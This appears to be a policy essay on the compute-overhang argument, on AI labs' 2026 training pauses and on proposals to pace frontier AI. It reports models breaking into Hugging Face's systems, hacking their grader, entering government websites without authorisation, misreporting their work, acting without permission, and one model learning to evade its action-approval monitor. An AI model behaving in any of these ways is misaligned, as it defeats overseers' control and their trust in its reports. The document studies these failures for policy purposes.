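The comparison with a light bulb shows that AI could become far more efficient, but not that an AI would find the improvements quickly. The evolutionary example is also suggestive, but it concerns a single transition over a very long period. The models themselves would provide better evidence. If each modest gain in ability only modestly increased how fast AI improves AI, a threshold would look less likely. If a small gain suddenly multiplied the rate of progress without a matching increase in compute, that would count heavily against the idea that takeoff stays slow when chips are already in use.

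Their second reason is that developers can use their training hardware to run copies of a model as soon as training ends. Suppose a company trains a model on one million chips and each copy needs 1,000 to run. It can immediately run 1,000 copies. If it had trained a larger model on four million chips and each copy needed 2,000, it could run 2,000 copies. Using more of the world's hardware for training would then make the overhang larger on the day training ended, when it mattered most.

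Moving early solves this problem only if it narrows the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* includes that gap alongside unused investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. In this model, a pause can backfire, as advocates of speed argue: when timelines are short, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of takeoff. But increasing investment can do the same, because using up one kind of overhang enlarges the others and lets developers run more AI researchers when takeoff begins. Someone who accepts this model therefore has reason to keep improving software but to avoid buying more chips.

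Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that early access to stronger models would solve the underlying safety problem. Developers do not know how to make AIs reliably care about what their designers want, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that training more AIs as early as possible does not teach developers how. Soares has argued that much of the necessary work is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. If so, calendar time matters a great deal, and a pause provides it even when researchers have only older models to study.

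### Measurable tests

Several measurements would help to show whether building AI sooner is safer:

- Chip orders and data centre construction after a credible halt. If usable compute stops growing, the halt creates no compute overhang.
- The rate of progress after a halt ends. If developers resume at their old pace or more slowly, delay does not cause a jump. Some companies' slowdowns in 2026 may serve as small natural experiments, although a company that slows alone can learn from rivals who carry on.
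- The change in forecasts after a surprising advance. If a one-year surprise brings expected human-level AI forward by nearly a year, almost no late time is gained.
- Serious failures for each comparable gain in capability, at different speeds. If fast and slow periods produce similar numbers, a jump may be no more dangerous than a climb of the same size.
- The earliest model on which researchers could have produced each important safety result. If most results would have been possible on much older models, late time is worth less than advocates of speed believe.
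- The number of copies that a company's training chips could run. If the number keeps rising as training runs grow, keeping chips busy does not prevent a sudden expansion.

None of these tests is decisive alone. A failure rate is weak evidence about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and the last test would require companies to disclose internal data. But together the tests could show that advancing AI reduces safety more than it improves it, even if some overhang is real.

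No AI company appears to have named a result that would make it drop the overhang argument. In 2023 OpenAI promised to reconsider continuous deployment if the dangers outweighed the benefits, but that was a general condition about releasing models. The company did not say how much compute would have to accumulate, or how small the speedup in progress after a delay would have to be, for it to conclude that waiting was safer.

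Without such a commitment, proponents can reconcile the argument with almost any evidence. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's essay imagined two worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and accelerating lowers the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the second, overhang matters, and accelerating raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. The commenter treated the two worlds as equally likely for the sake of the example and favoured acceleration. On those figures, acceleration would still be the better choice if the second world had only a 3 percent chance of being real. But if acceleration raised survival in that world from 5 percent to only 6, the second world would have to be more likely than the first to justify acceleration. Because the conclusion depends on the size of the benefit, a company that relies on the argument could start by publishing its own estimate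 of it.

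## Company decisions to hold back, and the reasons given

Without a stated test of the overhang argument, outsiders have to judge AI companies by what they do. An argument about the safest pace of AI should sometimes support slowing down. Gradualism does so when the next model would be a large step, or when developers still have a lot to learn from the current one. The overhang argument does so late in development, because its purpose is to make takeoff slow.

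OpenAI and Anthropic have held back models or training several times since 2019, citing misuse, the danger of a race and, in 2026, models that attacked real systems during tests. No AI company appears to have given compute overhang as a reason to slow itself down.

### Early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs, but released only a version about a twelfth the size of the largest. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little because it did not yet sell access to its models.

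Anthropic gave up more by holding back Claude. It trained the first version in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In an essay on its approach to safety published that month, the company said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first and did not want to speed up AI progress by showing off new abilities. It released Claude once publicly available models had nearly caught up. By then, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and become the best-known company in the field.

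OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The system card, a document on the model's risks published with it, discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that a release sets off a race in which safety standards fall and timelines shorten. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending months on safety work before the release. It also recruited forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the release would affect rivals. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and announced the model quietly.

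OpenAI did not wait another six months. The forecasters' work was a rare attempt by a company to estimate how its own pace affects everyone else's, and the result favoured delay. The system card also treats shorter timelines as a danger, whereas three weeks earlier Altman had described short timelines and a slow takeoff as the safest combination. The two views could be compatible if the benefits of a slower takeoff made up for the harm of shorter timelines, but OpenAI did not make that argument in either document.

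### OpenAI's halts in 2026

In the summer of 2026, during an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then resumed this work piece by piece under tighter controls.

A second worry concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities that dates from 2023, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without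 human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer" before releasing the model, "but hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

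The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests where models could attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research efforts, so the pause cannot explain all of it.

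OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. Work on products continued, however. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the compute used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million. At the revenue OpenAI expected for the year, it would take in that much in one to four hours. The estimate excludes staff time and any losses from delaying training.

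OpenAI paused training again in September, after disclosing that its agents sometimes exceeded their instructions and that some had entered government websites without authorisation. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the pause applied to the company's most advanced models and had no end date. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

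On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models instead, though Beaumont called this a delay. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

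OpenAI has described another halt, involving a model built to work on its own for long periods. The model had learned the blind spots of the system that approved its actions, so that each step looked acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI stopped using the model internally, built new tests from the incidents and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions. The company learned about a danger from limited use and fixed it before going further, as gradualists recommend.

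GPT-6.1 Astra is a less encouraging case for gradualism. In 2025 OpenAI had argued that developers make each system safe by learning from the one before. On 1 September it called Astra its most aligned model to date, and within four weeks it was withholding the next version for dishonesty and overreach. Evidently, lessons from one model can fail to carry over to the next, even when the change between them is modest.

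In August, Altman explained the slowdown by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. OpenAI had made a similar promise in its 2023 statement, so the halts are some evidence that it meant what it said. OpenAI did not mention overhang in any of its three statements from 7 August to 1 September, either as a reason to pause or as a reason to keep the pause short. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the world's stock of AI chips grows by only about 4 percent in two weeks.

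Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that cynics would say the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out, wanted to slow their spending before going public, or had run out of compute. Siegler also took seriously the possibility that the companies were alarmed by their own models. A company short of compute would lose little by halting, since it could use the freed chips for other work. But a shortage would not explain why OpenAI withheld a finished model that it expected to be better than its predecessor at long tasks and at writing.

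Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the September decision but disliked how OpenAI had made it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

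### Anthropic's looser policy and its delays

By the start of the summer, Anthropic had a weaker commitment to pause than it once had. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards it should have in place as its models become more capable. Under the original version, Anthropic would pause training if those safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. Supporters of such policies thought the promises could work without being absolute, because they expected companies to try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own published standards.

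In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. The revised policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument does not depend on overhang, since it would hold even if no chips accumulated during a pause.

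Six months later Anthropic seemed to be applying the new policy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, then its best model. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

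Around the start of September, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet.

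Anthropic said it had used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it trains models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Nolan reports that these transfers began in April, before the incidents, so the pause does not fully explain them.

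A company can pause some training without slowing down overall, but outsiders learned of the pauses only afterwards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and he wanted the pauses to produce more serious controls. By then more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI if necessary.

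On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, particularly to protect the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy to run it.

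Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a trick. Outside evaluators could also check, since Anthropic has begun giving some of them access similar to an employee's.

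Investors did not seem to think the announcement would cost Anthropic much. The company's shares had dipped below their initial sale price the week before, but rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what a delay costs over a year. Amodei has also written that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but adds that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

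### Which way the arguments pointed

Compute overhang is mostly irrelevant to a decision to withhold a finished model, because the developer has already done the training and can use its chips for something else. Withholding the model can still enlarge a capability overhang, because people cannot get used to abilities they have not seen. Delaying training lets chips and better methods accumulate before the next run. Limiting the use of AI in AI research slows takeoff directly.

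| Decision | Did gradualism favour it? | Did the overhang argument favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing GPT-2 in stages | Yes, because people could adjust to each version | Little bearing |
| Keeping Claude private for most of a year | No, because the public saw less of what AI could do | No, if surprise makes later investment more sudden |
| Holding GPT-4 for about seven months | Partly, because it allowed testing but made the public step larger | No, for the same reason as with Claude |
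| OpenAI's training halts in 2026 | Yes, because safeguards had fallen behind | Little bearing on a halt of a few weeks |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly, because the model was unsafe but the next public step will be larger | Little bearing |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Yes, if developers use the time to learn | No, because chips and methods build up before the run |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on better AI | Yes | Yes, because it slows takeoff |

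Claude's case shows how easily trying not to speed up AI can conflict with trying to avoid a sudden surge of investment. Anthropic kept the model private to avoid speeding up AI. If Christiano was right about late, sudden investment, releasing Claude in 2022 would have brought some of the money earlier and made the reaction to ChatGPT less abrupt. Anthropic thought it was better to postpone the investment, even though it had a commercial reason to release the model.

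Gradualism is also hard to apply to GPT-6.1 Astra. Releasing a deceptive model just to keep the steps small would be foolish. But if OpenAI keeps training stronger models while withholding the ones in between, the public will eventually get a system much more capable than the last one it used. A developer that wants small public steps therefore has to slow training as well as releases, as OpenAI did for at least part of September.

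The 14-day wait is the only decision in the table that the overhang argument clearly supports. Amodei proposed it to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. His explanation does not depend on any stock of unused chips.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026) first argued for pacing in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause "made little sense" when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

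He thinks that today's models, by contrast, are an almost endless source of insight about how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, and they spent that time on alignment. Under his definition of pacing, companies would take the time they need to make each model safe rather than halt, outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so, and progress would "still seem fast."

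This closely resembles the fourth premise of the overhang argument, that time with capable systems is more useful for safety than time before they exist. Anyone who holds that premise should want to slow down at some point, and Amodei says that point has come. Christiano thought it had come by 2023, at least three years earlier.

But Amodei's argument lacks the premises that make overhang dangerous. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. One is that AI began to drastically speed up its own development around the summer of 2026. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of agents pursued targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Neither reason concerns accumulated chips, and he does not mention overhang when explaining what the extra time is for.

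He claims only that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, not that it would have made later progress more sudden. A useless pause may still deprive the world of some benefits of AI, but it does not make catastrophe more likely, so his account provides no safety reason for having gone faster in 2023. It supports the weak version of the argument at most.

Amodei's account of 2023 is also open to doubt. Early that year, Soares and the safety researchers Alexander consulted thought there was already plenty of useful work to do with existing models. Anthropic had kept Claude for safety research in 2022, which suggests it saw some use for time with a model of that generation. Amodei could concede all this and still argue for slowing down, because his case requires only that time is worth more now.

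The case that Anthropic has been acting on a long-held principle would be stronger if the company had said in advance which abilities would make slowing down worthwhile. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy came close to this by tying a pause to what models could do and what safeguards existed. Anthropic gave up that commitment about seven months before Amodei's essay, then slowed down at its own discretion. OpenAI's slowdown on Astra followed a published rule more closely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to hold back development until it had the right safeguards.

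Writing in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but he does not say what would change its mind. He does not include the risk of a compute overhang among these reasons against pausing.

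He does concede that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Anthropic hopes to press its rivals to adopt careful practices by showing that they are possible, which he says works better when the company is ahead. Mowshowitz objects that racing towards superintelligence to spread good practices also encourages others to race. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade, because even Anthropic's own practices fall far short of what the danger requires.

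### What the concessions are worth

Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period. As an experiment, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer was hardly worth discussing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate.

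Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, regards even 84 days as generous, because the figure assumes that nothing advances during each wait and that "no technological overhang is produced." He uses overhang to argue that a short delay gains less than it seems to. He concludes that Anthropic should stop for good rather than go faster, or at least not count on brief waits to save anyone.

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much catching up would take place. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the results of its model, which are medians of very wide ranges:

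- If a developer kept up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.
- A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement in the models, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.
- The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

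The four weeks are a third of Häggström's 84 days. The comparison is rough because the two estimates concern different milestones, but much of the difference probably comes from work that continues during the waits. Researchers can still use the previous model, improve methods and plan the next training run.

The pretraining delay has a small effect for the same reason. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so when the run begins in January it can use whatever methods the company has developed since November. This small algorithmic overhang makes the delay look bad by the overhang argument's own standard. If the next model arrives 42 days late and dangerous AI arrives only two or three days late, people lose about 40 days of having the next model before dangerous AI arrives. On timing alone, the delay would be worthwhile only if a day with the next model were worth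 at most 5 to 8 percent more than a day without it.

Amodei also defends the delay as time for Anthropic to improve its security and alignment work before it trains the model. A stolen or badly aligned model could do harm from the day it exists. The value of the delay depends on what that work achieves. Outsiders could judge it better by what Anthropic's evaluators found in January that they would not have found in November than by the number of weeks it lasted.

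Lifland supports longer waiting periods and considers the 14-day experiment useful practice, but the AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have a lead of many years over China, so the group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. A delay of two to four weeks is very little compared with that aim, and even the proposed law would provide only a few months.

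Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström rejects this on principle, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with rough numbers, saying that if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 percent when somebody else does, Anthropic makes things worse by stopping alone.

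Those numbers count against stopping, but they do not rule out waiting longer than 14 days. Suppose a 90-day wait raised the chance of success from 80 to 85 percent if Anthropic still got there first. The wait would be worthwhile unless it reduced Anthropic's chance of getting there first by more than a fifth, for example from 50 percent to below 40. The size of that reduction depends on how far ahead Anthropic is and how much its rivals gain from each week, which the company is better placed to estimate than its critics.

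## Proposals that use overhang or gradualist reasoning to justify restraint

People who worry about a growing stock of unused compute can call for using it up, as Altman's 2023 argument suggests, or for stopping its growth. Those who think society should meet AI in small steps can likewise ask companies to release models sooner or to develop them more slowly. Since 2025, people outside the leading companies have published several proposals for restraint. These would limit chips and training runs, move compute from research to other work, or delay companies' internal use of the new models they train.

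### Limits on hardware

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI known as Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4, and require approval for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspectors. A cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

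Larger clusters could keep running existing models for customers. By Stein-Perlman's measure, which counts what developers could do if the rules let them, the treaty would therefore create a very large overhang. The data centre that could have repeated the Grok 4 run in three weeks could reach Plan S's limit in about an hour. In 100 days it could complete a run about 2,400 times the limit.

Scher and colleagues call this danger "breakout", in which a country abandons the treaty and tries to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Their draft lets the treaty's governing council limit yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling, while still allowing old chips to be replaced and the total stock to grow modestly. It also restricts research into more efficient chips and better ways of making them. The research limits would prevent most of the 16-fold rise in computing power per dollar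 that Belrose feared over a ten-year pause. If the council let the stock of chips grow by 5 percent a year, it would be only about 1.6 times as large after a decade.

But the limit on production is optional. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed, so either government could block the limit if it wanted a reserve of chips in case the treaty collapsed.

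Scher and colleagues also considered shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips. A country that then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild its supply, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because they think inspectors can track chips and check how people use them, and because they want the world to keep the benefits of existing AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several other plans, including one that limits training compute and one that would pause the production of new AI compute worldwide.

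Leaving the chips in service is safe only while the models on them are fairly harmless. *The Closing Window* argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them, and that it would be far easier never to train such a model. Hadshar and Lintz valued time with very powerful systems because safety researchers could learn from them, but under Plan S, the existing chips could run copies of such a system.

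The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the clusters inspectors must find will shrink at the same rate. If that size starts at 16 H100s, inspectors would have to track single chips after three years. A single discovery can also bring about two years of this progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Stopping this research would prevent an algorithmic overhang, but a research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike having to restrict research at all.

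A second proposal, the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), would build the limits into the chips. Each chip would have a licence for a fixed number of operations and would stop, or slow down sharply, once it had used them up. An authority could then halt chips already installed in data centres by declining to renew their licences. Chipmakers could add a basic version through software updates within about a year, although a well-funded owner might tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years to develop.

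The proposal also includes national quotas for chip production, which governments could adjust in response to factors such as "hardware stockpiles". The quotas would limit how much compute accumulates. The pause is meant to be temporary, but Al Ramiah and colleagues do not discuss what should happen to the accumulated compute when it ends. Advocates of speed expect the jump in capabilities at that point.

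Their licences could help at that point, because an authority that can stop chips can also restart them gradually. If the world had four times as much compute after a halt, regulators could spread the increase over a year by raising the total available for training by about 12 percent a month. That would be slower than the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Regulators would also have to allow for better methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

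### Moving compute to other work

The AI Futures Project has proposed rules that leave the number of chips alone and change what companies do with them. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered the US government four options:

- Pause improvements to frontier models for a while, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. They regard this as a stopgap.
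- Require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, with the code and results of that research made public.
- Let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Set a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors enforce it.

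Under the second option, only 5 percent of a company's compute would remain for everything else, including making models more capable. If the safety work is published, auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, which is hard to define. A company gains little from hiding capability research in work that its rivals can read.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best of the four if regulators can make it work, though even their illustrative figure compounds to about 11 percent a year. They note that letting developers advance when they have a strong safety case allows "more time with capable AIs", which people could use for safety research and improving institutions. Hadshar and Lintz gave the same reason for starting early.

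*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) describes how a company could account for its compute. The company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, on which model, and whether the results fed into training. It would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and use both AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs made AI more capable. Work that served both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. The company would publish the totals regularly, and an independent auditor would check them.

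The following example shows how a company might then reallocate its compute. The percentages are rounded, so they do not add up to exactly 100.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean propose a stricter limit than the one in the example, with at most 15 percent going to capabilities from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to establish a more durable arrangement, such as Plan S.

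The chips would still be there when the limit ended. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and spends 64% of them on capabilities, and the limit cuts that share to 15%. If its compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's stock of compute recently did, it ends the year with 260 units, 39 of them for capabilities. If the limit then lapses and the company returns to 64%, it can spend 166 units on capabilities, more than four times as much as the day before.

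Reallocation could leave a larger compute overhang than a halt would. Critics of the overhang argument expect developers to buy fewer chips during a pause, but a company that shifts its chips to serving paying customers earns more and has good reason to keep buying. Wider use would, however, narrow the capability overhang, since people would get more out of existing models.

Having to turn away customers it had just won would slow the company's switch back. Training also normally needs faster connections between chips than serving customers does, and Scher and colleagues suggest using slow cables to restrict chips to permitted work. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that reduced the bandwidth needed for training across many sites by a factor of about 100. Much capabilities research also consists of running models rather than training them, such as having AI agents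 write code, and chips set up to serve customers could do that immediately.

A gradual end to the limit would be a better safeguard. If regulators raised the permitted share from 15 percent by five percentage points a month, companies would need about ten months to return to the old level, and the audited disclosures would show whether anyone had moved early. Belrose doubted that governments would manage this process well, but the disclosures would at least give them the information to try.

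### Releasing models before using them

In 2025 OpenAI used gradualism to defend releasing its models. Two proposals from late 2026 use it to justify restraint, by making release a condition for using a model in further AI research.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) proposes that a company may use a model to build its successor only after the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. This amends the waiting period Amodei wants in law, which does not require release. A company could still keep its best model private, but it would have to do its research with older ones. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, such a rule would have barred it from using that model to build the more capable ones it planned to work on instead.

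Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, interfaces, legal work and extra training, which slow down a company that wants to reach superintelligence first. If AI begins to take over whole office jobs, each release may also provoke a public reaction that the company could avoid by keeping its models to itself. Even if public models stayed the same number of months behind, the gap in ability would grow as progress sped up.

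A week earlier, Brinton had proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies use only publicly released models for internal research, without a minimum period. Brinton used a chart in a METR report to calculate that the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models averaged about 5 points on the report's capability index, the AECI, between late February and late September. The chart dates internal models from when most employees could use them, so it leaves out any earlier use by a smaller group. The average shows that there was a gap at one company, but not whether it was growing, as Patel predicts. Brinton thinks the rule would not slow AI enough on its own, but favours it because it is clear and would not cost the companies much revenue.

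Withholding a model can widen the gap if development continues. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the public for more than four months, and tentatively advises against delaying a release unless development also slows. Patel's and Brinton's rules would write this link between release and development into regulation.

Some people object that the best internal models are already too powerful to release, because a determined user might get around the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company with such weak safeguards should be even more afraid to let the model build its successor. He compares keeping the model internal for that purpose to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the point as a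 recommendation to take the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one.

The reply is convincing about loss of control. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping a stranger make a weapon, there is little reason to trust them to catch it sabotaging the next model. The reply is less convincing about misuse. Patel claims that the problems of public release are a subset of those a company must solve before letting a model build its successor. But a model that does exactly what it is told could be fairly safe when used by a small, vetted staff and very dangerous when used by millions of strangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) acknowledges that testing before release can prevent many harms by outsiders, but argues that internal use and training need their own oversight.

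Patel says companies should take the time to make their models safe, and his rule lets them shelve a dangerous one. But the 90 days begin at release, so each extra week of testing beforehand delays the model's use in research by a week, which gives companies a reason to rush. He also suggests that public versions might refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for it. The public would then get no direct experience of the ability most likely to make takeoff fast.

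### Delaying use but not training

Concern about overhang can also influence the details of a slowdown. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies wait a fixed number of days after registering a new model with an auditor before using it internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear. It would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a model to deal with a specific incident.

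Training could continue throughout the wait. annawang considered blocking training too but decided against it, partly because "delaying training results in an algorithmic overhang." Blocking training would also discourage developers from submitting versions for testing, since each submission would hold up their work.

Suppose a developer registers a copy of its model every day, and its staff must wait 10 days before using each copy. After the first 10 days, they can switch each morning to the copy registered 10 days earlier. They are always behind the training run, but each copy is only one day's training better than the last, so the steps stay small despite the delay. If the developer registers a copy only once every two months, each step is much larger.

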